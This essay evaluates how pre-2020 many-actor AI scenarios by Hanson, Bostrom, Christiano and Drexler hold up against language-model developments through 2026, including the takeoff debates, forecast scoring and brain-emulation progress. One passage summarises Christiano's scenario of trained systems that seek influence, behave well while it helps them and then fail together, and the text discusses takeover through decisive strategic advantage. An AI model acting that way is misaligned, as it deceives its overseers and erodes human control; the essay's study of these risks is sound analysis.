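# How pre-2020 multipolar AI scenarios fared against the language-model era

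## Many-actor AI futures written before 2020

In a multipolar scenario, several AI systems, or the people and organisations that own them, hold comparable power and none can dictate to the rest. The opposite is a singleton, a world with one decision-making agency at the top. Between 1994 and 2019, four writers worked out what a many-actor world with advanced AI might look like: the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and the technologist Eric Drexler. All four wrote before language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, came to dominate the field. They gave few firm dates, but were much more definite about who would build the systems, what form customers would get them in, how quickly one developer's advances would spread to others, and who would earn the money. Events from 2020 to 2026 provide the first evidence on those claims.

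### One power or many

The term "singleton" comes from Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) gives a singleton's top agency two powers: it can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. Besides a dictatorship, a singleton could be a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that nobody can thwart, or even a moral code that everyone adopts because its followers reward each other for following it. It may also contain a great variety of people pursuing their own ends, as a liberal state does. According to Bostrom, all these arrangements can solve coordination problems on a global scale.

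In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used "multipolar" for outcomes without a singleton. *Superintelligence 17*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, defines it more briefly as no single agent taking over the world. Taken literally, that would include a world with one overwhelming leader who stops short of conquest, so the usual sense adds that several actors hold comparable power.

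The distinction mattered partly because a singleton and a world of many powers can go wrong in different ways. If one state among many ruins its economy, its rivals overtake it, some of its people leave, and better ideas arrive from abroad. A bad singleton has no other states to correct it in these ways, and Bostrom compared it to having all one's eggs in one basket. A world of many powers can suffer arms races that every participant would prefer to avoid, and evolutionary pressure towards ways of life that nobody chose. In 2005 Bostrom thought a singleton was more likely than not to form eventually.

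The dispute also affected how people should prepare. Much of it concerned "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on a later round of the dispute, explains why the type of takeoff matters. If takeoff is sudden and happens inside one project, the theory needed to make the system safe has to be ready beforehand, with no chance of trial and error, but whoever runs the project holds all the controls. If takeoff is gradual and spread across the economy, there is time to test weaker systems and involve governments, but nobody is in a position to steer. Someone deciding in 2010 whether to work on the mathematics of a single machine's goals or on the design of institutions was in effect betting on which kind of takeoff would happen.

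The main proponent of the one-project picture is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. In this picture, some project builds a system that is good at improving AI. The system improves itself, which makes it better at making further improvements, and within a few hours to a few years it is far ahead of everyone else. Bostrom calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Yudkowsky's favourite evidence is the gap between humans and chimpanzees. In an exchange about Christiano's work (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), he said that chimps have at least 95% of the brain technology that humans have but less than 10% of the effect on the environment. He also expected the world economy to grow at an ordinary rate until the end. This complicates any test of his view, because he too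 would expect a run of quiet years with many competitors beforehand.

### The texts

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994), published in the small magazine *Extropy*, is the earliest of these scenarios. Hanson looked for a future technology whose social effects could be worked out even while most other things about the future remained unclear, and settled on the "upload", later renamed the em, short for brain emulation. An upload is a computer model of a particular scanned human brain that behaves as that brain would. The scenario assumes that engineers learn to copy brains before they learn to design intelligence from scratch. Most of the consequences then follow from ordinary economics, because a copied adult needs no upbringing or training. Hanson imagined an upload who is a contract lawyer and who agrees to further copies as long as each can repay the loan for its own hardware and still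 find life worth living. A few such lawyers are enough to lower pay across the trade to the lowest wage that any one of them will accept. Total wealth rises meanwhile, so people who own shares or land can come out ahead even as the value of their labour falls. Nobody directs the process, and without a world government or a strong international agreement, a ban would only delay it until some country went ahead. Hanson advised people to diversify their assets and to integrate uploads fully into society, since segregated groups tend to revolt.

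*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff in late 2008. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the results to itself until it can dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart understood better than almost anyone what computers would make possible, and he had a skilled team building tools to improve their own work, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and displaced nobody. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He then listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. The lead grows when a design depends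 on a few crucial choices or when early wins make later ones easier, and it shrinks when information leaks, standards are shared or firms depend on one another's inputs. Yudkowsky accepted all of these and added one that accounts for much of their disagreement, recursivity, which he defined as the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood it.

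The book-length version of the emulation economy, *The Age of Em*, followed in June 2016. Hanson (2016) assumed that emulations ("ems") are cheap and applied standard results from physics, economics and other sciences to one area of life after another. By the time scanners have copied about 1,000 people who compete for jobs, and engineers have found about as many useful tweaks to their minds, nearly all wages are within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting an em's hardware. Most of the pay goes to the 1,000 most productive "clans", each consisting of all the copies of one human. The economy doubles every few weeks. Em labour is in such demand because other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human ability when this starts. Hanson also assumed competitive markets with little regulation, but allowed that strong global coordination could prevent the fall in wages if anyone managed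 the surveillance it would need. *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Fitch's interview with Hanson, cites his estimate that the scenario has less than a one in a thousand chance of being completely accurate.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* discusses multipolar outcomes fairly briefly, mostly in chapter 11. As *Superintelligence 17* summarises the chapter, Bostrom supposed that cheap substitutes for human workers arrive quickly, in a world with little regulation and strong protection of property. Under these assumptions, human wages fall to about the price of the substitute, possibly below what a person needs to live on. Capital earns all the income, which is enormous, and people without capital depend on charity or redistribution. If new minds can draw on a common pool of resources, their numbers grow until the resources run out. This largely matches Hanson's economy, except that Hanson's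 ems earn wages, so labour's share of world income rises, whereas Bostrom counts AI as capital. Bostrom also questioned whether a multipolar world would last, and considered several ways a singleton might form later, including a second technological leap and unification by treaty. A world with many AI powers in 2026 is therefore compatible with his long-run view.

Christiano (2018) moved the argument from emulations to machine learning. *Takeoff speeds*, his blog post of 24 February 2018, argued for a continuous acceleration spread over the economy rather than a breakthrough inside a small group. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of a powerful AI is easier to build, so somebody builds it earlier, and it has nearly as large an effect on the world. Incredibly powerful AI therefore arrives in a world that very powerful AI has already transformed, where rivals own systems almost as good.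 He predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, against the 3% or so that produces today's doubling time of around 25 years. Christiano called this "slow takeoff", but in Bostrom's usage, as AI Impacts records it, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Most of what Christiano had in mind would count as moderate by that definition. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts Christiano's probability of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

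*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how a world with many AI actors might go wrong, and was meant to replace the stock image of a malicious machine that surprises its makers and seizes power. The post assumes that AI is already in broad use and that nobody has solved the problem of making AI systems try to do what their users intend. In the first half, machine learning makes people much better at reaching measurable goals, such as raising profit or lowering reported crime, but not correspondingly better at achieving what those measures stand for. People gradually lose control, with no clear moment of crisis. In the second half, training happens to produce systems that seek influence for its own sake. They behave well while doing so helps them gain influence, then fail together during a war or other disaster. Competition makes it hard for states to slow down, because those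 that do "rapidly fall behind economically and militarily".

Two months before that post, in January 2019, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford published Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*. Drexler thought the field had based its idea of advanced AI on human beings, and so imagined a single agent with its own goals. In a 2018 talk that previewed the report, he proposed starting from how people actually make AI. Research and development produces systems that perform particular tasks with bounded time and resources. As people automate more of these tasks, including those of AI research, they create a growing collection of services that together can do anything a general intelligence could, including develop new services. Progress in AI still speeds up further progress, but it takes place across a whole technology base. Agents, such as self-driving cars, are among the products in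 this world. Drexler meant the model partly as description and partly as advice, since he thought building AI this way was safer, but he did not claim that it rules out dangerous agents.

### Language models, 2020 to 2026

None of these writers built a scenario around language models, the technology that arrived. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and calculates how likely each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary is to come next. To write an answer, the program picks one of the likely pieces, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Trained models of the same design differ in their weights (also called parameters), which are numbers that the program combines with the input at each step. A large model has many billions of them.

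Training finds good values for those numbers, which start out random. The training software feeds in real text, compares the model's prediction with the piece that actually came next, and adjusts each weight slightly to make the right piece more probable. It repeats this over an enormous body of writing. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers, people's ratings, and mathematics or programming problems whose solutions a computer can check. All this takes a great deal of computing capacity (compute), which costs a lot of money for a leading model. But the finished weights are just a file. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run one copy of the model or thousands, and each copy starts with everything the model learned in training.

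Many developers keep a model's weights private and sell access through an application programming interface (API). A customer's software sends text to the developer's computers, which run the model and send back the answer, usually for a fee based on the amount of text. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and such models are called "open-weight".

OpenAI, then a small research laboratory, presented its model GPT-2 in February 2019, a month after Drexler's report. GPT-3 followed in 2020, with 175 billion weights, and OpenAI sold access to it through an API. In November 2022 the company released ChatGPT, a chat interface to a later model, which became a mass-market product. GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Anthropic and Google launched rival assistants the same year, while Meta released the weights of its Llama models, at first only to researchers. In September 2024 OpenAI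 introduced o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a comparable model, R1. During 2025 and 2026 developers increasingly sold their models as agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own actions. Programming was the first large use of these agents.

### Seven expectations

The texts overlap, and some of their claims depend on others. Separated out, and stated as claims about the structure of the AI world, they come to this:

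1. Emulations come first. Engineers copy human brains into software before they can design human-level AI from scratch. This is Hanson's premise, and Christiano and Drexler do without it.

2. Copied labour earns subsistence wages. Once a capable worker is something one can duplicate, pay falls to near the cost of running another copy. Hanson derived this for emulations; Bostrom's version applies to any cheap substitute for human workers.

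3. AI takes the form of services in place of one agent. General ability comes from many task-focused systems that people combine, and agents with bounded jobs are some of the products. The claim is Drexler's.

4. Capabilities spread fast. Leaks, common standards and trade between firms let followers copy most of what a leader does, as Hanson argued in 2008.

5. Computing power is the basic resource, and control of it stays dispersed. Hanson's ems rent their hardware in competitive markets, where no single owner can shut the others out. The dispersal is more an assumption of his economy than a forecast he argued for, which makes this the least explicit expectation of the seven.

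6. No leader runs away. Progress is continuous enough, and spread widely enough, that no project gains a decisive strategic advantage. Hanson and Christiano both held this against Yudkowsky, Christiano with about a one-in-three chance of being wrong about the speed.

7. Competition erodes caution. Firms and states that slow down for safety lose ground to those that do not, so each has a reason to hurry even when all of them can see the danger. Bostrom's worry about arms races and Christiano's 2019 post both lead here.

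## How to score a scenario after the fact

Scoring a forecast requires a date, a recognisable outcome and, ideally, a probability. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022) lists four criteria for anyone who wants credit as a forecaster: they should publish their forecasts beforehand, word them so that people will agree on whether the event happened, attach numbers, and make enough forecasts to rule out luck and cherry-picking. The many-actor AI scenarios were published beforehand but mostly did not meet the other three criteria.

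Even a forecast with a date and a number can leave room for argument. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a study by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, includes a 1980 forecast that the world's population would grow by 55%, from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual population in 2000 was about 6.1 billion, a rise of about 50%, so whether the forecast was right depends on how much error one allows. According to the study, vague wording can make an old forecast impossible to judge, and this problem is often worse for long-range forecasts.

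Scenarios are even harder to score because most of them are conditional. In Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, an interview about *The Age of Em*, Hanson said he had taken one very specific scenario to show how much detail standard theories could supply, and that it "may not happen". Under a proposal held by Open Philanthropy, Hanson would likewise state assumptions about AI in a world where no one actor dominates, then work out their social consequences. If the assumptions turn out false, the consequences are neither right nor wrong. Scenarios also rarely have dates, so a believer can always reply that the prediction will still come true. Each scenario also combines many claims, some of which can be right while others are wrong. Hanson's emulation economy, for example, includes claims about which technology arrives first, about wages and about hardware markets.

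### The surprise test

The most thorough attempt to score any of this material is *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (1a3orn, 2023), which covers the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. ("Foom" is the debaters' word for the sudden, one-project takeoff that Yudkowsky expected.) 1a3orn first chose a single document to work from, the collected debate, which runs to about 700 pages and includes a live debate in 2011 and later essays. Using one document limits cherry-picking and guards against faulty memories. For example, Yudkowsky later recalled telling Hanson that humans have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", which he took as a hint that general intelligence does not need a separate part for every skill. 1a3orn searched the document for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and did not find the argument.

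1a3orn chose claims about which strong evidence had emerged in the 15 years after the debate, preferring those the debaters made more than once. For each claim, 1a3orn imagined one person who had believed Hanson and another who had believed Yudkowsky, and asked which of them would have been more surprised by later events.

The clearest case is Cyc, a project led by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat to build AI by writing down knowledge by hand. To record that Bob is an engineer, a Cyc worker links an entry for Bob to an entry for engineer through a relation meaning "works as". A separate program then draws conclusions from chains of such facts, of which Cyc now has about 25 million. Hanson admired the project. He accepted Lenat's diagnosis that AI systems learned slowly because they had so little knowledge, and he expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's. Yudkowsky thought Cyc was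 close to worthless. To show why, he proposed replacing every English name in a system with a random string and seeing what the system can still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play exactly as well as before. Cyc might still be able to count, but in Yudkowsky's view it would contain no knowledge of the real world.

Language models do not build on Cyc, and they surpass it at almost everything. That would have surprised someone who shared Hanson's expectations in 2008 far more than someone who shared Yudkowsky's, so 1a3orn gave the point to Yudkowsky. Hanson's hopes for Cyc have not strictly been refuted, though. The company behind it still has customers, and they can check how it reached a conclusion, which is hard to do with a neural network. By 2011 Hanson had conceded only that Cyc might have too little content, or content of the wrong kind.

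1a3orn considered five of the claims fairly easy to call. Yudkowsky won the one about Cyc and the one about AI arriving before brain emulations. Hanson won two about how readily AI systems and projects share what they have learned, and one about the importance of hardware. The verdict on two other claims depended heavily on how one read them. One was whether AI would need the knowledge that people have built up over centuries. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without seeing any human games, and Yudkowsky counted this in his own favour. Hanson answered that it was very weak evidence, because he had always allowed that narrow tools could improve quickly without such knowledge. Language models are evidence for Hanson's view, since they learn from a large fraction of everything people have written. 1a3orn thought neither man had been clear enough to claim the point.

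1a3orn concluded that Hanson probably did a little better overall. Depending on how much weight each topic gets, the result could range from a draw, for a reader who cares a great deal about Cyc, to a comfortable win for Hanson.

### Disputes over the result

Some commenters on the review thought it read Hanson too charitably. They argued that his enthusiasm for Cyc came from a deeper belief that intelligence requires a lot of separate engineering for different skills, and that if this were true, deep learning should hardly have worked. If they are right, Cyc should count for much more than one item in five. Another commenter would have given Yudkowsky the point on sharing, because developers mostly train each new system from scratch. Another reread the debate and thought Yudkowsky had done better in it.

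In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky claimed that, judged by later history, he "came off better than Robin Hanson in our FOOM debate". Jotto999 dismissed this as an opinion formed after the fact. In the comments on Jotto999's post, Christiano said that neither side had a clear upper hand, though on the whole he preferred Yudkowsky's side of the 2008 disagreements. He thought Hanson had been especially bad at predicting dates, having put human-level AI some 300 years away. None of the five clear calls in 1a3orn's review is about dates, which may partly explain why its verdict differs from Christiano's, since the result depends heavily on which questions are scored.

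Christiano counted one of Yudkowsky's central ideas against him, that a very small group might build an AI that takes over the world. By 2022 the leading projects cost billions of dollars. A commenter called habryka replied that OpenAI had only about 30 people when it released GPT-2 and perhaps 60 at GPT-3, and Christiano answered that neither model was anywhere near taking over the world. Christiano was measuring the size of a team that can leave everyone else behind, while habryka was measuring the size of a team that can reach the frontier. The argument moved forward only ten months later, when another commenter, Zack M. Davis, counted 290 people on OpenAI's list of contributors to GPT-4 and habryka agreed that this was evidence against his position.

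A harsher objection is that none of this was forecasting. One commenter on the 2023 review distinguished the skill of predicting the future from the skill of writing things that later readers will take for correct predictions, and called the second one astrology. The commenter argued that if people still disagree about a prediction after its time has come, it may have been astrology all along. The charge is fair for parts of the debate, including the exchange about human knowledge, but not for all of it. Davis pointed out that Hanson had predicted that AI able to read and use Cyc would be feasible well before AI able to read and use ordinary human writing. That is a claim about the order of two events, and language models reversed that order, so the prediction was wrong even on a charitable reading.

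Unclear claims also tend to make the people who made them look better than they should. In April 2022 the forecast date for an early form of general AI on Metaculus, a website that pools many people's predictions, moved about five years closer. Yudkowsky asked whether it might be saner to forecast what the forecast would be in three years. A month later the date moved closer again by a similar amount, and he called his question a successful advance prediction. Eli Tyre, another commenter, noted that if the date hadn't moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking, and most people would have forgotten the question.

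### Putting numbers on surprise

The surprise test is an informal version of a standard calculation. Let M be the many-actor view, S the single-project view and E something that has since happened. Then:

odds of M against S after E = odds before E × P(E | M) / P(E | S)

P(E | M) is the probability that someone who held M should have assigned to E in advance, and P(E | S) is the same for someone who held S. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly E favours one view over the other.

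Suppose, with invented numbers, that E is the event that at least three firms sell models of about equal ability, and that E had a probability of 60% under M and 20% under S. The ratio is three to one, so a reader who began with even odds should now think M three times as likely as S, a probability of 75%. A reader who began by thinking S four times as likely as M should still slightly favor S, at odds of four to three.

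Many striking facts have a ratio close to one. Ordinary economic growth up to 2026 is one of them, because Yudkowsky expected it too. If that growth had a probability of 90% under M and 85% under S (invented numbers again), even odds become about 51 to 49. Similarly, Yudkowsky gets little credit for expecting the Metaculus forecast to shift by five years at some point in the next three years, because, as one commenter noted, forecasts on the site move so much that most of its users would have expected this too.

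Combining several observations also risks counting the same fact more than once. Three independent observations, each with a ratio of three to one, would together give 27 to one. But if three firms have models of about equal ability, it is not very surprising that their prices are also close and that customers switch between them. Multiplying all three ratios in full would count much the same fact three times.

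The weakest part of the calculation is the two probabilities, because nobody wrote them down in 2008. Davis thought this made the surprise test too subjective, since explaining afterwards why events were less surprising on one's own view is not much harder than defending the view itself. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tried a remedy in *Conditional Trees*, interviewing 21 AI experts and three highly skilled general forecasters and collecting 75 questions whose answers would significantly change the participants' views about AI risk. People who have said beforehand what would change their minds have less room to reinterpret events later. It is too late to do this for the pre-2020 scenarios, and any probabilities assigned to them now are reconstructions.

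Christiano and Yudkowsky managed to agree on one bet with stated probabilities. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave 16%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025, so the result favours Yudkowsky by two to one. Christiano had expected the result to be mostly noise. The bet also concerns the speed of progress, and provides very little evidence about how many developers would share in it.

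### Hanson's odds on his own book

Unusually, Hanson put probabilities on a whole scenario. In *The Age of Em* he expected his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions held, and at least 5% without that condition. He gave the scenario almost no chance of being accurate in every detail, but a guide can contain mistakes and still be useful. If the book is useful only when its assumptions hold, the two figures taken at face value imply that he gave the assumptions about a one-in-six chance (5 divided by 30). *AGI Timelines* (2016), a blog post written as the book came out, names slow progress in other kinds of AI as one of the most important assumptions.

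Three years later, Hanson was far more confident. In "Why Age of Em Will Happen" (dated 9 July 2019 in *Our Future*, Arjun Panickssery's archive of his posts), he gave an "unconditional 80% chance" that the book would be a useful guide and offered to bet on it at even odds. Greater confidence in the old assumptions could not have produced this jump by itself. If the book has a 30% chance of being useful when the assumptions hold, being certain of them raises the overall chance only to 30%.

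Hanson changed his mind about how much the scenario needed. He now argued that ordinary software would improve gradually, with no single team inventing general AI, and that brains would remain better at broad, tangled tasks, as he had argued in *How Does Brain Code Differ?* That would leave plenty of work for emulations whenever they arrived. He thought the book would still be fairly relevant even if emulations earned only 10% of world income soon after appearing.

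Hanson's claim is very hard to test as worded. He claimed that within the first D doublings of the economy after emulations become as cheap as the median human worker, there will be a period when more than X% of world income pays for emulation work, and that his book will be a useful guide to that period. He gave no values for D or X, and did not say who would judge whether the book was useful. More importantly, the claim cannot fail until cheap emulations exist, however capable other kinds of AI become and however many jobs they take. Someone who accepted Hanson's bet because they thought emulations would never arrive could be right and still never win it.

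### Four verdicts

Since a scenario can be right in one part and wrong in another, it makes sense to judge its claims separately. Four verdicts cover the possibilities, as things stand in December 2026:

- Held: events match the claim as its author stated it, and they were clearly less likely on the rival view. A match that both sides expected is not enough.
- Held in part: the claim combines several things, and events bear out some of them and contradict others, or it is right about one part of the AI industry and wrong about another.
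- Failed: events have gone in a direction that would have greatly surprised someone who believed the claim. Strict disproof is not necessary, or Cyc would still count as promising.
- Not yet testable: the claim's starting condition has not occurred, or everything seen so far is about as likely on either view.

Hanson's 2019 claim about *The Age of Em* is not yet testable. The book's premise that emulations will arrive before other kinds of human-level AI is easier to judge, because it would be proved wrong if another kind arrived first, even if emulations never arrive.

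## The expectation that brain emulations would come first

In arguing for emulations, Hanson compares two routes to human-level AI. To emulate a brain, engineers need a scanner fine enough to record how its cells connect, a model of how each type of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and computers cheap enough to run all the cells together. They do not need a theory of intelligence. If every part behaves like the original and the connections are right, the whole should behave like the original person. Similarly, programmers who imitate an old games console's chips in software can run its games without knowing how any particular game works.

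Hanson expected that building intelligence without copying a brain would take far longer than emulation. In his view, intelligence consists of many abilities and pieces of knowledge, which researchers have to supply through many small innovations. To estimate the pace, he asked AI researchers how far their own specialities had moved towards human ability in the previous 20 years. A typical answer was 5 to 10% of the way, and at a steady rate, reaching human ability would take two to four centuries. He thought emulation might take only about a century. He therefore expected emulations to arrive while people still did most mental work, and to take over nearly all of it quickly, since each would be a copy of somebody who could already do a job.

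In 2019 Hanson added an argument about how new technologies replace old ones. Some do so almost everywhere, as asphalt did on busy roads, but people still walk despite cars, and builders still use wood despite steel. Hanson thought the old technology lasts longest where uses vary widely and where both old and new come in many forms. Mental work varies enormously, so he expected ordinary software to displace people gradually. Software's one great advantage was that it ran on chips, which keep improving, while neurons do not. Emulations would remove that advantage by running the brain's own "software" on the same chips, and he expected them to take back many of the jobs that people had recently lost to computers.

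Hanson also expected the brain's software to stay competitive. Programmers divide their work into modules that communicate through narrow, fixed interfaces, so that one team can change its part without understanding the rest. This makes programs quick to build, but they "rot" as the modules and the world around them change and fit together less well. Brains are far more integrated, and their parts share abstractions that took evolution and a lifetime of learning to develop. Hanson inferred that, for a long time, matching brains at what they do best would cost more than anyone could realistically invest.

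### How firmly anyone held it

According to 1a3orn's review of the 2008 debate, Hanson considered emulations only marginally more likely than hand-coded AI to come first. He made an even-odds bet on this with Joshua Fox. The bet will be settled when artificial minds of at least human-level general intelligence first routinely control more computing power than ordinary biological humans do, counting human brains as computing power. If emulation-based minds control more of the artificial minds' share than other artificial minds do, Fox owes Hanson whatever $3,000 invested in S&P 500-type funds on the day of the bet is worth by then. Otherwise Hanson owes Fox that amount. The two later agreed to decide doubtful cases by whether the outcome is closer to a copy of the cell connections in one particular human brain or to the general algorithms in the AI journals of the day. The bet is void if its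 terms no longer make much sense.

Hanson gave an economic reason for expecting emulations first. Bacteria, cities, languages and legal codes have accumulated detailed adaptations to their surroundings, and the more of these a system has, the harder it is to redesign from scratch. The human mind is among the most intricate such systems known, and the world economy has adapted to human minds. He therefore expected any new kind of mind that could inherit most of this detail to have a strong advantage.

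Bostrom, by contrast, thought AI was fairly likely to arrive before brain emulation, even if emulation research went quickly. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, from the same series of notes on his book, describes the two routes as developing intelligent algorithms by hand and replicating a human brain in great detail. In the book, Bostrom judged that emulation would very probably work in the end, because it needs incremental engineering more than theoretical breakthroughs. But he thought a partly understood brain could give engineers enough ideas to build a brain-inspired AI first.

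It is less clear whether Anders Sandberg, who wrote a technical roadmap for brain emulation with Bostrom in 2008, expected emulation to come first. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* cites his median estimate of 2064 for the technology. That date is compatible with either order, depending on when one expects other kinds of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work a person can. The same page notes that researchers tend to expect the first AGI to come from something other than emulation. So the emulation-first view was mainly Hanson's, and a failure of that view counts much less against the other many-actor scenarios.

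### The premise that failed

Language models contradicted the second half of Hanson's comparison. Developers applied one general training method, predicting the next piece of text, to a vast body of human writing, and the resulting models could translate, program, summarise contracts and answer medical questions. Developers did not need separate innovations for each skill, and most of the skills improved together when they used more computing power and more text. Hanson could not have anticipated this from his survey of specialists, because the survey rested on the assumption that each speciality would keep advancing separately.

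Whether this refutes "many small innovations" depends on what the phrase means. Language models have made it very hard to defend the view that every ability needs its own innovations, but the view that progress comes from many modest improvements by many people has survived much better. 1a3orn defended the latter view by citing a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a hundred little things rather than a few big ones. A commenter replied that the main difference was much more computing power, and that the key idea of the transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models, was very simple.

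Hanson had told AI Impacts in advance that he would be interested in examples of big, "lumpy" innovations that made a large difference to a system's performance, since these could change his mind. The transformer is the obvious candidate, but whether it qualifies depends on how well older network designs would have done with the same data and computing power.

He had also come close to describing what happened. In 2011 he wrote that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously", and that future superintelligences would owe their abilities mostly to vast mental content and computing resources. Language models fit that description well. But if progress depends on hardware, it should speed up when investors buy much more hardware, and a rate measured over 20 years of modest budgets will be far too slow. His error was therefore mainly about pace, but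 it was enough to defeat his argument, which requires brain emulations to arrive before ordinary AI.

His 2019 argument about software has fared worse. Artificial software no longer has to be modular in the way he described. Training adjusts billions of weights together, and much of a model's knowledge is not confined to a separate module. Language models do go out of date as the world changes after their training ends, but developers can train replacements. He also described some investments as too large to be realistic, but companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI.

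His reason for the bet with Fox has held up better than the bet itself. He allowed that a new kind of mind might inherit the brain's accumulated detail if engineers either adapted the existing system or created a new framework that most of the detail could move into. Language models arguably did the second, through human writing. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the limit of this with a language model trained on someone's diary, which can imitate the diarist's style and opinions. If a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will probably make one up, whereas a true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it has none. Most employers are paying for skills, though, and text can transfer many of those without reproducing the person.

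### Where emulation stands

The diary example illustrates the difference between a simulation and an emulation, which matters for judging recent progress. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a simulation if it produces the same outputs as the original, and an emulation only if it does so through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. They call a model "whole-brain" if it includes at least 90% of the brain's neurons. The table shows how far research had come by September 2025, when they published their survey.

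| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Recorded at once | Modelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | About ten complete maps | About half the neurons | Basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged; tracing unfinished | About 80% of the brain | Particular circuits and reflexes |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete for both sexes | Tens of thousands of neurons | Whole-brain models of feeding and grooming circuits |
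| Mouse | About 70 million | 1 mm³ of visual cortex, about 120,000 neurons | About 1 million neurons | Patches of cortex with partly inferred wiring |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³ of cortex, less than a millionth of the brain | Tiny regions, in patients | Human-sized networks of simplified neurons, as tests of hardware |

Scanning has improved the most. To map a brain, researchers fix it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. They then use AI to trace each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct the mistakes. The cost per neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm map to roughly $100 for recent zebrafish work. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would still cost about $7 billion and a human brain more than $8 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace.

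Recording a living brain is more difficult. No one has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while distinguishing single cells and single spikes (the electrical pulses neurons send). Researchers need such recordings because a wiring map shows which neurons connect but not exactly how each responds. They have had a wiring map of the worm since 1986, but 40 years later nobody has faithfully emulated its 302 neurons. Hanson was right that emulation needs no theory of intelligence, but it does need an accurate theory of cells, which has proved much more demanding than it sounds.

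The best-known result of 2026 has the same gap. In March the San Francisco company Eon Systems demonstrated a simulated fruit fly that walks, turns and grooms its antennae. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) explains that these movements come from a copy of 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections, running in a simulated body. Each model neuron adds up its incoming signals, gradually loses charge and fires when the total passes a threshold. The connections never change, so the fly cannot learn or remember anything. Producing recognisable behaviour from wiring and such simple cells is impressive, but a human copy with the same limitation could not hold a job for long.

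In September, a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, about 166,700 neurons, advanced the field again. Pinheiro (2026) reports in *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft* that within weeks hobby programmers had connected versions of the fly's nervous system to Minecraft, Doom and even trading bots, but adds that this is not mind uploading. A single graphics chip can run an insect's entire nervous system, so computing power is no longer the obstacle at this scale.

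Work on humans is taking a different path. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) covers a plan, announced in November, to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. It is still unclear whether the plan is feasible and how useful the model would be. Hanson's economy requires copying the connections of particular people, but a model like this could predict a lot about brains in general without doing so.

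Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 survey, roughly estimates that if researchers first succeed with an animal of under a million neurons, a convincing mouse emulation would cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and a human one would cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. He said the mouse emulation could easily cost ten times as much and arrive ten years later, and the human one could arrive 20 to 50 years later. Even his central estimates depend on costs continuing to fall steeply, since $1 billion allows about $14 per mouse neuron and tens of billions allow less than a dollar per human neuron.

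Lack of money is part of the reason for the slow pace. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Someone defending Hanson could say that emulation fell behind because hardly anyone worked on it. But investors funded language models because early versions were already useful, whereas a partly emulated brain has no obvious customers.

### What an emulation would cost to run

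*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, gives the most detailed estimate of what it would cost to run a human emulation. It was posted under the name djbinder, probably Damon Binder, a former physicist who later worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy. The memo estimates that one emulation running at human speed would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, that would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour.

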